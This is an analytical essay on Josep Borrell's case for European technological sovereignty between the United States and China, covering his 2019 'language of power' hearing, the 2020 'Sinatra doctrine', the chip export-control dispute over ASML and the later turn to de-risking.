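# Josep Borrell on European technological sovereignty between the United States and China

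## 2019: Borrell's office and the call to learn the language of power

Josep Borrell Fontelles (born 1947) is a Spanish Socialist politician who trained as an engineer and an economist. He was the European Union's foreign policy chief from December 2019 to late 2024 and is now president of CIDOB, an international affairs think tank in Barcelona. His European Commission CV (2022) lists him as Spain's minister for public works, transport and telecommunications (1991–1996), president of the European Parliament (2004–2007) and Spanish foreign minister (2018–2019).

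Borrell argued that the EU must learn to use "the language of power", by which he meant using trade, regulation, finance, technology and military means as leverage for a single strategy. He also wanted Europe to deal with Washington and Beijing in its own way, a view nicknamed the "Sinatra doctrine" in 2020. Over the years, his argument focused more on technological sovereignty, which means having enough control over key technologies that no outside power can use Europe's dependence on them to dictate its choices. His post let him argue for that goal but legislate very little of it.

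### Two jobs and few levers

Borrell was both the EU's High Representative for foreign and security policy and a vice-president of the European Commission, a joint role known as HR/VP. As High Representative, he chaired meetings of the member states' foreign ministers, could put foreign policy proposals to them, and headed the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic corps. As vice-president, he sat in the Commission, which proposes EU laws and runs trade policy.

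Even the appointments to the two posts were separate. The European Council, where heads of state and government meet, appointed him High Representative on 5 August 2019, according to the preamble of the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2019/1393* (2019). The parliamentary hearing that autumn formally concerned only the Commission vice-presidency, according to European Sources Online, a documentation service. In *Answers to the European Parliament Questionnaire to the Commissioner-designate*, Borrell recalled the "intense debate" over creating the post of High Representative in the convention of 2001–2003, where he represented the Spanish parliament.

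Ministers decide foreign policy by unanimity as a rule, so any one of the then 28 governments could block a sanction or a common position. The EU treaty also excludes legislation from this field. It does let ministers take certain decisions by qualified majority, and a government can abstain "constructively", which lets the others go ahead. Von der Leyen (2019), in her *Mission letter* to Borrell, told him to seek out the majority-voting clauses. At the hearing he proposed to begin with sanctions, human rights and civilian missions, where he expected least resistance. However, governments must agree unanimously before they extend majority voting any further.

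Borrell told members of the European Parliament (MEPs) that majority voting alone could not solve the problems of foreign policy. When a Czech Green asked him to back binding EU rules on arms exports, he answered that the EU institutions had no mandate to monitor member states in this area. He added that only cautious steps were conceivable because decisions required unanimity and governments were widely split. Le Taurillon, a pro-European magazine, reported that he also ruled out the "communitarisation" of foreign and defence policy, meaning its transfer to the EU's ordinary supranational procedures.

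Technology policy follows different rules, because most single-market and trade measures need only a qualified majority of governments and, usually, a majority in Parliament. But commissioners other than Borrell prepared those measures. The Centre for European Policy's *Von der Leyen's tasks for the new EU Commission* (October 2019) lists Margrethe Vestager as responsible for the competition department and for coordinating digital policy. It places the departments for industry, communications networks and technology, and the defence industry and space under the internal market commissioner. Thierry Breton, a former chief executive of the technology company Atos, took that post, and Phil Hogan became trade commissioner.

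Breton also had "technological sovereignty" in his written instructions, which the Alzheimer Europe notice *Thierry Breton has been confirmed by MEPs as the European Commissioner-designate* (2019) quotes. At his hearing in November, he told MEPs, "We have to work on our technological sovereignty", and named 5G, artificial intelligence, cloud and quantum technologies as the means of making Europe a "key industrial player", according to the European Parliament's *Hearing of Commissioner-designate Thierry Breton*. In 2024, von der Leyen put the phrase into a job title and gave the job to Henna Virkkunen of Finland. Agence Europe, in *Finland's Henna Virkkunen appointed European Commissioner for Technological Sovereignty*, compared the role to the earlier portfolios of Vestager and Breton.

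Von der Leyen instead gave Borrell a coordinating role. He was to chair a group of commissioners on "a Stronger Europe in the World", brief the whole Commission on foreign policy every week, and help her link the EU's internal and external policies. In his written answers, Borrell listed industrial and digital policy among the internal policies he wanted to connect to diplomacy, and said he would also take part in the commissioners' group on digital affairs. He could also co-sign policy papers with the Commission. Through these channels he had to persuade others, because the Commission decides collectively and he was one of its 27 members. He had his own right of proposal only in areas where every government had a veto, and others drafted the laws that a majority could pass.

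### Strategic autonomy before Borrell

The EU already had a term for this ambition, "strategic autonomy", but in 2019 it was still used mostly in defence. The term has its roots in French strategic thinking. Csernatoni (2021) explains in *The EU's Rise as a Defense Technological Power* that from the 1990s it typically meant that the EU should be able to run modest military operations, especially in its own neighbourhood, independently of the United States and NATO.

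EU leaders first agreed on the term "strategic autonomy" in December 2013, "without much fanfare", according to *European Strategic Autonomy*, a paper from the IAI, an Italian institute of international affairs. They were discussing the arms industry, and reasoned that a more integrated and competitive "defence technological and industrial base" would bring jobs and innovation and could also make Europe more autonomous. The idea therefore included technology from the start, but only military technology.

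In June 2016 the phrase moved into general foreign policy, when the foreword to the EU Global Strategy set out "the ambition of strategic autonomy". That November the foreign ministers supplied the formula that officials have repeated ever since. The Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on implementing the EU Global Strategy* (2016) called for the EU to have the "capacity to act autonomously when and where necessary and with partners wherever possible". The document deals with security and defence throughout, and the ministers added that NATO remained the foundation of collective defence for its members. Borrell used the formula in his written answers three years later, again about defence, but he put acting with partners wherever possible before acting alone when necessary.

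The meaning of strategic autonomy widened in stages. *EU strategic autonomy 2013-2023*, a briefing by European Parliament researchers, dates the purely military phase to 2013–2016. From 2017 to 2019, the term meant defending European interests in a hostile world of Brexit, Donald Trump's presidency and a more assertive China. The pandemic of 2020 shifted attention to foreign supply chains, and from 2021 the term covered nearly every EU policy. In 2016, ministers had been asking whether Europeans could act abroad without American help. The briefing's later definition is the capacity to act "without being dependent on other countries" in strategically important areas. An EU able to send an army corps abroad could fail that test if it lacked a supplier of semiconductors.

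### The United States and China in 2019

By the time Borrell came before Parliament, the United States and China had come to compete largely over technology. China's government had published its industrial plan, *Made in China 2025*, in 2015. The plan selected ten sectors, including robotics, electric vehicles and advanced information technology, and aimed for Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of core components and basic materials by 2025. American officials saw this as a plan to displace foreign firms through subsidies and forced technology transfer, in which foreign companies must hand over know-how to enter the market.

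The Trump administration began imposing tariffs on those grounds in July 2018, and China retaliated. By September 2019 the American tariffs covered well over half of US imports from China. The two governments announced a partial truce on 13 December, when Borrell had been in office for less than two weeks.

The dispute between the United States and China reached Europe through Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, so American firms needed a licence to sell it chips or software. This export control, a government limit on selling sensitive goods abroad, targeted a single company's supply chain. Washington was also pressing European governments to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks, the next generation of mobile telephony, arguing that Beijing could use the equipment for spying or sabotage. Csernatoni describes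 the same worry in European capitals about "high-risk vendors" from China. Europe had alternatives in Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland, two of Huawei's few serious competitors. But network security was a national matter, so each government made its own choice about Huawei.

The United States also put pressure on Europe. A week before the hearing, the Brussels economics institute Bruegel published *Questions to the High Representative and Vice-President-designate Josep Borrell* (2019). The post treats China's growing influence over individual EU countries and its blurring of economic and military aims as a concern. It also calls Washington's use of the dollar and the US financial system to enforce its preferences a blow to Europe's sovereignty. Iran was the obvious case. The United States had left the 2015 nuclear agreement, which the EU still supported, and European companies that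 kept trading with Iran risked losing access to American banks. Political scientists call this weaponised interdependence, meaning the use of another country's reliance on one's goods, technology or finance to coerce it. In The Japan Times (2021), Borrell used almost the same words to describe the situation the EU's new leaders faced in December 2019.

### The statement of 7 October 2019

Borrell's opening statement to Parliament's foreign affairs committee takes up only a few pages in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *Intervención del ministro en su comparecencia ante la Comisión de Asuntos Exteriores* (2019). He told the committee that it would be a "conceptual rather than a geographic" statement, and it is structured as an argument.

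Borrell began by saying that the EU had counted on rules since the fall of the Berlin Wall, and that a "logic of power politics" was now challenging them. He cited broken arms embargoes and the war in Ukraine as evidence. He added that states were using trade, technology and finance to compete, and that these had become "political weapons". In his written answers, he said that cyberattacks, sanctions, tariffs, currency devaluations and forced technology transfers had replaced bayonets as weapons. He also said the EU had to draw on its internal policies for leverage if it wanted to be a player in world politics "and not just a payer".

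Borrell then argued that Europe had "the instruments to play power politics". He said the EU set rules and standards that others followed, had a powerful common trade policy, and had some of the strongest diplomatic capacity in the world. In his view, its budget, added to those of the member states, made it a "financial super-power". He judged two instruments too weak, the international role of the euro and the capacity for military action. The member states, he said, had spent about €260 billion on defence in 2018, some 40% of the American total, but could deploy only a fraction of the forces that the United States could.

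Borrell argued that the EU lacked a common purpose. He said the challenge was to put its instruments "at the service of one strategy", which required governments to be united and the EU to act consistently at home and abroad. In a widely remembered sentence, he said the European Union "has to learn to use the language of power".

The budget is the weak point, because nobody in Brussels can spend the national budgets, which make up by far the larger part of the impressive combined total. Trade policy and standards are better examples, since the EU does act as one in those areas, but other commissioners ran them.

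He turned to the two big powers only after this. He said Europe had to find its position amid "growing US-China strategic competition" and promote its own approach, "avoiding being squeezed between the two of them". The Europeans "are and will remain allies of the US", he said, though with legitimate complaints about its unilateral moves. He called China "as much a systemic rival as an economic opportunity and partner on global issues", and expected it to work within the rules and offer reciprocity in trade and investment. He wanted Europe to be able to defend itself while it worked for a multilateral order, without becoming the third corner of a "G3" of strategic rivalry.

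The day after Borrell's call to learn the language of power, Renew Europe (2019), the liberal group in Parliament, announced that it would back him and cited the call as one of its main reasons.

Borrell's general argument about power was complete in October 2019, but he listed technology as only one weapon among several, and the speech does not yet contain his later views on it. He used the word "technology" once and did not mention artificial intelligence, "strategic autonomy" or "technological sovereignty". His written answers do call for clear rules for digital platforms and more openness about algorithms, but as a remedy for disinformation. In the exchange that followed, China had its own heading only in connection with "connectivity", the building of transport, energy and digital links abroad. Asked for his priorities, Borrell named the Western Balkans, the EU's eastern flank and Libya.

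### What the phrase left open

In *How Can the EU Learn the Language of Power?*, Vassilis Ntousas (2019) asked what learning this language would mean in practice and raised four difficulties. He was writing for the London institute Chatham House on 3 December, in the new Commission's first week.

He wondered how quickly the EU would move on hard power, and whether acting autonomously would distance it from NATO or Washington. In October, Borrell had given no timetable but had addressed the second question. He said that NATO was and would remain the cornerstone of collective defence for most member states, that a stronger European defence would reinforce it, and that the EU should be ready to act where the alliance was not involved.

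Ntousas also thought the EU would have to learn to compartmentalise as great powers do, standing up to Beijing on human rights or the purchase of European infrastructure while still cooperating on climate. Borrell's description of China as rival, opportunity and partner already implied this approach, and he had praised Chinese moves on climate change while demanding reciprocity.

Funding was a harder problem, because von der Leyen wanted 30% more for external action in the next seven-year budget just as Britain's departure was about to leave a gap in it. In his opening statement Borrell had asked governments to spend their defence money better and together, which is sensible but does not fill a gap in the EU's own budget. In his closing remarks he also made a general plea for funds to match the EU's ambitions.

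The October statement has least to offer on the last difficulty, internal politics. Ntousas asked how the EU could preach the rule of law abroad while some of its own members violated it, and how much power governments would really cede for faster decisions. Borrell had called for unity and promised to work for it. But in his closing remarks to the committee, published in the hearing record *The European Union's foreign policy in challenging times*, Borrell Fontelles (2019) said that the member states found it hard to reach a real common position on the United States, China and Russia, though they did better with middle powers and single issues. He said they tended to avoid debating the great powers for fear of exposing their divisions, and ended up with something technocratic. Gulf Times quoted his description of the whole system as "policy-light and process-heavy". By his own account, then,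 the EU was least able to form "one strategy" on the United States and China, the two countries his argument was mainly about.

Bruegel had raised a further problem before the hearing. The EU had long kept economic policy and foreign policy separate, which made sense as long as the United States guaranteed both Europe's security and the trading system. Washington and Beijing no longer kept the two apart, and Bruegel asked whether the EU should follow them. It welcomed closer coordination, but saw "good reasons" for keeping some policies independent of foreign relations. Competition policy is the clearest example. Companies that expect the Commission to judge mergers on the law would see it differently if it also weighed its China policy, and EU rules are influential abroad in large part because they are predictable. Borrell wanted to use that influence as an instrument of power, but in October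 he did not say which EU policies, if any, should remain independent of foreign policy.

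## 2020: The "Sinatra doctrine" and its critics

In October 2019 Borrell called for a single strategy but did not say what it would mean for dealing with Washington and Beijing. He explained much of this in 2020, when the pandemic exposed Europe's reliance on foreign supplies and relations between the United States and China worsened.

### From a remark to a doctrine

Borrell brought up the Sinatra song around the end of May 2020, while China was preparing a national security law for Hong Kong. On 29 May, after a video conference of foreign ministers, he told reporters that China was "a competitor, a partner, an ally, a rival" all at once. A journalist asked why the EU had not signed a joint statement on Hong Kong by the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. He replied, "We do not need to join other people's statements", according to the official transcript, *Video conference of Foreign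 Affairs Ministers* (2020). He also said that sanctions were not the way to solve problems with China.

China Banking News places the Sinatra remark at the same press conference, but the transcript does not contain it. It probably comes from an interview with a group of European newspapers, which the European External Action Service (EEAS) announced on 4 June in *Several Outlets* (2020). "We have to be like Frank Sinatra, no? My way", Borrell says in The Irish Times' *EU's undiplomatic diplomat seeks third way between US and China*. He explained that Europe would not join the American side against China because Europe and the United States did not have the same interests there.

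Journalists called this the "Sinatra doctrine". A Soviet spokesman had used the name in 1989 for Moscow's decision to let its satellite states choose their own course, and Świeboda (2011), in *Europe's Sinatra Doctrine*, had already applied it to the EU. Borrell adopted the label himself in a blog post on 14 June, *In rougher seas, the EU's own interests and values*. He wrote that Europeans should be guided by what they "want and need", not by what outsiders expect. He also predicted that the US-China contest would continue whoever won the American election that November. Joe Biden won and kept most of Donald Trump's tariffs on China.

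### The argument of the essay

Borrell turned the slogan into an argument in an essay for the Spanish journal Política Exterior. The EEAS posted it in English as *The Sinatra Doctrine* on 27 August 2020, and the IAI and the Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, republished it in September.

He starts with China, which in his view had become more assertive, expansionist and authoritarian. His best example of assertiveness is China's response when Australia's prime minister asked for an inquiry into the origins of the coronavirus. China imposed tariffs of 80.5% on Australian barley and suspended licences that affected 35% of Australia's beef exports to China. His examples of expansionism are the militarised artificial islands in the South China Sea, which breach a 2016 arbitration ruling, and a rise in China's share of world military spending from just over 1% to 14% in thirty years. His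 examples of authoritarianism are mass surveillance, the treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang and the Hong Kong law. Western governments had welcomed China into the World Trade Organization in 2001 believing that trade would open up its politics, a theory Borrell thought China had disproved.

These arguments resembled American ones, but Borrell did not want Europe to follow American policy, because European interests "do not always coincide with those of the US". He said Europe and China were too interdependent to cut their economic ties, and put their trade at well over €1 billion a day. He also saw Beijing's cooperation on climate change as necessary, since China produced 28% of the world's emissions and the EU 9%. He argued that confrontation had badly hurt the United States too, citing a Moody's Analytics estimate of roughly 300,000 lost jobs.

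That last point supports Borrell's argument less than it seems to. If the tariffs hurt Americans too, they were a mistake by one administration, and a better American policy might suit Europe well. A more lasting difference is that the United States was defending its position as the leading power, which Europe does not hold. Borrell describes the rivalry as a struggle for "world geopolitical supremacy", but he makes little use of this idea in his argument.

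Under Borrell's doctrine, Europe should keep cooperating with Beijing on global problems such as climate, pandemics, regional conflicts and development in Africa, while protecting the technological sectors it needs for its autonomy. He presented this as a development of the EU's 2019 strategy, which had already called China a partner, a competitor and a systemic rival. The protective tools he listed were trade defence measures, the screening of foreign investment, a white paper on foreign subsidies and a procurement instrument that the EU had not yet adopted. These tools defend the European market but do not fund research or chip factories.

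Borrell also wanted to show that Europe could be firmer with China. He wrote that Germany, by far Europe's biggest exporter to China, sent only 7% of its goods exports there and 60% to other EU countries. He admitted that some companies were much more exposed. Volkswagen sold 40% of its ten million cars in China in 2018.

Export shares are the wrong measure for his purpose, though. They measure the sales Europe would lose in a quarrel, but technological sovereignty depends mostly on which imports it could not replace. Borrell himself had given a better example in The Irish Times when he said that nothing was easier to produce than a mask, yet masks had suddenly become critical. He asked readers to imagine the same shortage in infrastructure or communications.

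Borrell warned in the essay that if Europe did not correct the imbalance now, it would be too late in a few years, because Chinese products would keep moving up the value chain and Europe's technological dependence would grow. Borrowing a line from Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, he said Europeans must not end up choosing between "being a Chinese colony or an American colony". He gave evidence only for the risk of dependence on China. He named no American cloud provider, digital platform or chip designer, did not specify which technological sectors were key, and never mentioned AI.

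Borrell ended by asking Beijing to move towards a more balanced economic relationship by the end of 2020. He also hoped to conclude by then an investment agreement that the EU and China had been negotiating since 2013. They announced a deal in time, three weeks before Biden's inauguration, and the Carnegie Endowment noted that this raised eyebrows in Washington. The European Parliament froze the agreement in 2021 after China imposed sanctions on several MEPs.

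### The wider case of December 2020

In a December 2020 blog post, *Why European strategic autonomy matters*, Borrell applied the old defence term to data, 5G networks, investment screening and raw materials. In each field, a foreign company or government may gain control of something that Europeans cannot quickly replace, such as network equipment or a mine. In June, Borrell had recommended more diverse supply chains and stockpiles of strategic products, an approach close to what Brussels later called de-risking. In May, he had compared such stockpiles to the oil reserves that European countries keep because a crisis once cut off their supply.

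The post also forecasts that Europe would account for no more than 11% of world output within twenty years. It is too early to check the figure, but a decline is plausible. Borrell had pointed out in May that China's share had risen from 4% to nearly 16% in two decades. A shrinking share is a good reason for 27 countries to act together, but a weaker one for relying less on the United States, since a smaller Europe might need its allies more.

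Borrell was franker about the cost in a Euronews interview that month, *EU will lose supremacy unless it invests more*. He told Lazaro that Europe had to pay for its autonomy, in technology as well as defence, just as a young man who leaves home has to pay rent. He said that Europeans had held technological supremacy "until now" and risked losing it for lack of investment in innovation, but he did not say how much Europe should spend. He also overstated Europe's position, since by 2020 it already trailed American and Asian companies in cloud computing, consumer platforms and the most advanced chips.

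### Equidistance

Critics suspected from the start that "my way" meant standing equally far from Washington and Beijing. The Washington Examiner's *Top EU diplomat flaunts independence from Washington on China* quoted Mathieu Duchâtel, a China specialist at the Institut Montaigne, who called the June blog post "music to the ears of the Chinese leadership". Borrell had written in the post that the term "systemic rival" did not commit the EU to a "systematic rivalry". His critics also remembered emails leaked that spring, which showed that the published version of an EU report on coronavirus disinformation was milder about China after complaints from Beijing. Borrell denied that the complaints were the reason, but members of the European Parliament made clear that they did not believe him.

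The American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, rejected the idea of a separate European path. On 19 June, four days after a video meeting with Borrell and the EU's foreign ministers, Pompeo (2020) argued in *Europe and the China Challenge* that Beijing was forcing a choice between freedom and tyranny. He said there was no specifically European way to face that choice and no way to "straddle" it. He did not mention Borrell by name.

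Borrell replied in the August essay that independence from both powers "does not mean being at equal distance from them", because a long common history, shared values and NATO kept Europe closer to Washington. His conduct supports this claim. On 15 June, the day after the blog post, he proposed a "distinct bilateral dialogue" with the United States on China, according to the Bangkok Post's *EU diplo chief calls for special China dialogue with US*. VOA reported that Pompeo accepted the offer later that month. China Banking News also quotes Borrell as saying that the EU was "not neutral" in the confrontation.

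So the charge of equidistance misdescribes Borrell's position. He also has a fair answer to Pompeo, because a government can reject China's political system and still disagree with Washington about tariffs. Pompeo's remark that democracies should not depend on authoritarian states even supports Borrell's second pillar.

Borrell did not explain how being closer to Washington would affect European decisions. That closeness had not led the EU to sign the Hong Kong statement, and it did not settle whether to buy from Huawei. In June he had acknowledged that some member states wanted alignment with the United States and others wanted equidistance, and he had to find words that both could accept. Several of the ministers he worked for were still unhappy with the result in May 2023, when they told reporters in Stockholm that he was not firm enough with China, according to The National (2023).

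Later events give more support to Borrell's case for Europe having its own position. In July 2026 the EU accused China in a strategy paper of trying to reshape the global order. Bermingham's *EU accuses China of seeking to reshape global order* (2026) described the paper as some of the EU's strongest official criticism of Beijing. By October, according to Froman's *Trading Places*, Washington was seeking détente with China while Europe prepared for a possible trade war with it. Had Europe followed Washington's line, it would now be softening towards Beijing. But Borrell had based his denial of equidistance on values shared with the United States, and by December 2025 he was calling the American security strategy a "declaration of political war" on the EU, according to Prensa Latina's *Former European diplomat criticizes new US strategy* (2025).

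### NATO and American withdrawal

Atlanticists in Europe worried instead that if Europeans announced they could look after themselves, American voters might ask why their troops were still in Germany. They also worried that if Europeans spent money on their own structures, NATO might weaken before they had anything to replace it. Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, then Germany's defence minister, wrote in Politico in November 2020 that Europeans could not take over America's role as a security provider and should drop the illusion of strategic autonomy.

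Borrell never proposed to replace NATO. "There's no alternative to that", he said of the alliance in July, according to the EEAS's *EU Defense Washington Forum (July 8-9)*. Two weeks after Kramp-Karrenbauer's article, he countered in *European Strategic Complacency Is Not an Option* (2020) that the United States had many other problems and would value the alliance only as far as it delivered "actual value". He argued that Europe would therefore make the partnership healthier by taking on more of the burden.

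The evidence from 2020 mostly supports Borrell. That June the White House announced that it intended to reduce its troops in Germany. When the moderator in Copenhagen asked about the decision, Pompeo traced it to a review that had begun in 2017, two years before Borrell took office, and spoke of military needs in the Indo-Pacific, without blaming European talk of autonomy. Philip Breedlove, a retired American general and NATO's supreme commander in Europe until 2016, was relaxed about the June blog post and told the Washington Examiner that the EU did not want to look "herded" by the United States. A Central European official quoted in the same article expected the two sides to go on cooperating as closest allies. That view carries some weight because governments in that region depend heavily on American protection and have good reason to be nervous.

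Borrell's position is harder to sustain when technology and defence overlap. "One is either autonomous or dependent", he told Euronews. But if there is no alternative to NATO, Europe is dependent in defence by his own test, and its protector can ask for favours in other fields. The American campaign against Huawei was such a request, though some European governments had good reasons of their own to exclude the company. Borrell did not say how Europe could refuse a similar demand, for example on chips or data, from the country that guaranteed its security.

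### Vagueness

Days before the meeting with Pompeo, The Economist's *Europe's "Sinatra doctrine" on China* had credited Borrell for the effort behind his musical reference but questioned what he meant by it. The columnist wrote that avoiding a choice between the powers "marks the beginning of a policy, not its completion", and asked whether the EU would let Huawei build crucial infrastructure and what it would do if China invaded Taiwan. Janka Oertel, a China specialist at the European Council on Foreign Relations, told the magazine that the EU's formula of partner, competitor and rival had been "to a degree a cop-out from the start", because a country can hardly be an existential challenge one day and a partner the next.

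Borrell kept this formula in August. He argued, correctly, that the relationship was complicated. Governments do trade with rivals and negotiate with them about emissions. Oertel's point was that the roles conflict, and someone then has to decide which matters more. For example, Borrell's second pillar suggests keeping Huawei out of sensitive networks, but a ban could bring retaliation against European exporters and damage the cooperation he wanted under the first pillar. The essay gives no rule for weighing one against the other.

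Borrell admitted at a European Defence Agency conference that the meaning of the broader term, strategic autonomy, was unsettled ("We have to discuss about what does it mean"), but he refused to give up the term. *Fostering Europe's Strategic Autonomy*, a policy paper of December 2020, offers a better defence: strategic autonomy is "not a goal per se" but an organising principle. On this view, the term does not have to provide an answer to the Huawei question, just as "national security" does not have to provide the number of tanks to buy.

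That defence works if the principle leads to actual rules, as it did in trade. The Economist reported that the Commission was about to propose powers to block takeovers by companies with unfair support from foreign governments. Ten years earlier, free-traders would have called this a French plot. Now the Dutch, usually among the keenest free-traders, were proud to have suggested something similar. A year after the Sinatra remark, *Technocratic Mitigation*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, found that the label had faded but that Borrell had captured the EU's commitment to its own approach to China. The paper's term for that approach, "technocratic mitigation", fits the instruments in his essay well. Rules on subsidies and procurement formally apply to every country, so governments that disagree about China can still vote for them.

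No such rule exists for Taiwan, where the governments would have to choose a policy together. In the week of his Sinatra remark, Borrell still expected Xi Jinping and all 27 EU leaders to meet in Leipzig in September if the pandemic allowed. Organisers called off that date within days. They blamed the coronavirus, but insiders told The Economist that the Europeans also lacked a shared view on China. Borrell could supply "food for thought", as the Carnegie Endowment (2023) later put it, but the member states kept control of their own foreign policies. "We are not even a state," he had told The Irish Times when it asked whether the EU looked weak.

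## 2021 to 2023: Chips, supply chains and digital rules

Borrell's 2020 essay did not specify which technologies Europe had to protect. Chips became the first test, because in 2022 the United States decided to cut off China's access to the most advanced ones and wanted its allies to help.

### The American controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the restrictions covered processors of the "16-nanometre" generation and newer (a smaller number means a more advanced chip), with similar limits for memory. American firms now needed a licence to sell eleven types of advanced machine to any factory in China, and officials would presume against granting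 one if the buyer was Chinese-owned. Whether firms could sell older, general-purpose machines depended on what the factory produced. SMIC, China's leading maker of processors, could still buy them for its 28-nanometre plants but not for its 14-nanometre ones.

The American rule required American citizens and companies to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China. ASML, a Dutch company, makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that ASML told its employees in the United States to stop servicing customers in China. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. drops new export controls on the Chinese semiconductor* notes that the rule also expanded the "foreign direct product" rules. Under these, Washington claims authority over goods made abroad if they derive from American technology or software.

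The immediate damage was small. ASML (2022) said in its quarterly results that, on a first reading, the restrictions did not change the rules for lithography machines shipped from the Netherlands. Its chief executive, Peter Wennink, put the indirect effect at about 5% of the company's order backlog.

The larger pressure was diplomatic. Washington wanted the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling China their advanced lithography machines, and to keep their companies from filling the gaps that American firms had left. Their cooperation mattered because together they had more than 99% of the world market for the main lithography machines in 2019. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The Dutch had already stopped licensing exports of ASML's most advanced type, extreme ultraviolet,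 to China in 2019, so the argument was now about the older deep ultraviolet machines.

### The debate in Strasbourg

The Dutch and the Americans were still negotiating when Borrell addressed the European Parliament on 22 November 2022. "Certainly, the United States are our most important ally," he said, but in some cases the EU would not take "the same approach towards China". He hardly denounced the American policy, though. He described Washington's "drastic reduction of China's access" to technology as a decision that Europe had to take into account, according to the South China Morning Post's *EU will not follow US’ China policy, top diplomat says*.

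Reinhard Bütikofer, the German Green who chaired Parliament's delegation for China, said he had heard "a lot of generalities" and very little about the real state of relations. "There is no point in putting lipstick on a pig," he told Borrell. Hilde Vautmans, a Belgian liberal, attacked the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, for visiting Beijing and for forcing through a deal that let a Chinese state-owned shipping company buy into a terminal in Hamburg's port. She asked whether Europe had learned anything from Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

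Borrell saw nothing strange in the leader of a big exporting country travelling to China, and asked how often Angela Merkel had gone. He said Europe could not plan its future without considering a country as large and economically strong as China. When MEPs demanded unity, he replied that Parliament was not united on China either, according to Agence Europe's *Josep Borrell laments lack of unity on China in European Parliament*. He also pointed to the trade laws the Commission had proposed in recent years.

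Three days later Li (2022), a columnist for the state newspaper China Daily, praised Borrell in *EU should not let White House sway it* for striking "a more rational note". Li left out the part of the speech in which Borrell worried about Xi Jinping's personal hold on the party and the state, and about China's "hyper-nationalistic rhetoric".

Bütikofer had a point about the generalities, since Borrell said that Europe would differ from Washington but not which machines it should sell and which it should withhold. The members the newspaper quotes were no more specific. They criticized his tone and Scholz's trip and did not discuss chips. The decision was also not Borrell's to make. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* explains that the EU has no power to require export controls on chip technology. A 2021 EU regulation lets each member state control additional goods on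 grounds of public security, so the choice about ASML lay with the Dutch government.

### What the Dutch did

The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, had signalled that her government would not copy the American rules but would probably introduce restrictions "based on its own assessments", according to The Diplomat (2023). In late January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached a deal, which some officials preferred to call an "understanding". The Dutch order followed in June, and from 1 September 2023 companies needed a licence to export certain advanced chip-making machines. The Dutch government cited national security and called the step "country-neutral" in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). A year later it extended the requirement to more types of deep ultraviolet machine, saying in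 *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that it would judge applications case by case, "so this is not an export ban".

The Netherlands kept its own law and wording but moved much closer to American policy. The remaining differences had practical effects. Unlike the American rules, the Dutch ones did not stop citizens from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and the Netherlands had no equivalent of the American blacklist of companies. The delay mattered too, as Chinese imports of chip-making equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023, according to Financial Times figures cited by CSIS. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan. An American official would call this a loophole. From Borrell's point of view, it was also a result of having a separate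 European policy, and a Dutch company earned money while the rules differed.

Washington has since tried to close that gap. In December 2024 it extended its authority to foreign chip-making machines containing any American-origin chip, a category that, according to CSIS, includes practically every chip in the world. It exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would go further and push allies to match American controls on chip-making equipment or face American restrictions. It would also bar ASML from servicing machines that Chinese customers already own. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November 2026 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from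 China.

Four days later, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. The trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua that relays Politico's reporting. He called Europe's own controls effective and insisted there was "no leakage", as Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) also reports.

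Borrell's position of 2022 thus has more open support among governments now than it had then, and it has survived a much harder European line on China. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, judges that Europe's China policy is still "fundamentally defensive" and that European capitals do not share Washington's interest in undermining China's AI sector. This is close to what Borrell meant when he said the two sides' interests differ. But Congress and the White House may decide whom ASML, Europe's strongest source of leverage in the chip industry, can sell to. If ASML stops servicing its Chinese customers, Reiners expects that Beijing might retaliate against the Netherlands to deter others.

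### De-risking

The danger with Chinese supplies was that China could cut Europe off. By 2023 the EU had settled on the term "de-risking" for its response, which meant reducing only the dependencies it judged dangerous. It wanted to avoid decoupling, which would cut economic ties in general.

In May 2023 Borrell sent the EU's 27 foreign ministers a letter on China before they met in Stockholm. He never published it, but Rose reported its contents in *EU must not get caught up in China-US rivalry, says Borrell*. He wanted the EU to depend less on Chinese industry, particularly in semiconductors and artificial intelligence, while staying strongly engaged with Beijing. He rejected the idea of a "zero-sum game" between the United States and China with only one possible winner. He also warned that EU-China relations would suffer badly if China did not push Russia to withdraw from Ukraine.

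The Lithuanian foreign minister, Gabrielius Landsbergis, called the paper "in principle not bad" but wanted the EU to talk to China "from a position of strength". He said that Europe had instruments it could use as leverage to change China's position. Borrell had made the same argument in 2019, and Landsbergis was asking why he did not apply it. The letter made a demand about Ukraine, but China never met it, and the EU did not impose penalties on China comparable to those it imposed on Russia.

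Borrell argued for engagement with China partly because, he wrote, its economy would be the world's largest "in only a few years". That forecast has held up poorly. Three years later, China's economy is about two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, though it was already larger in 2023 when adjusted for prices. His argument hardly depended on the forecast, since an economy of that size is difficult to ignore either way.

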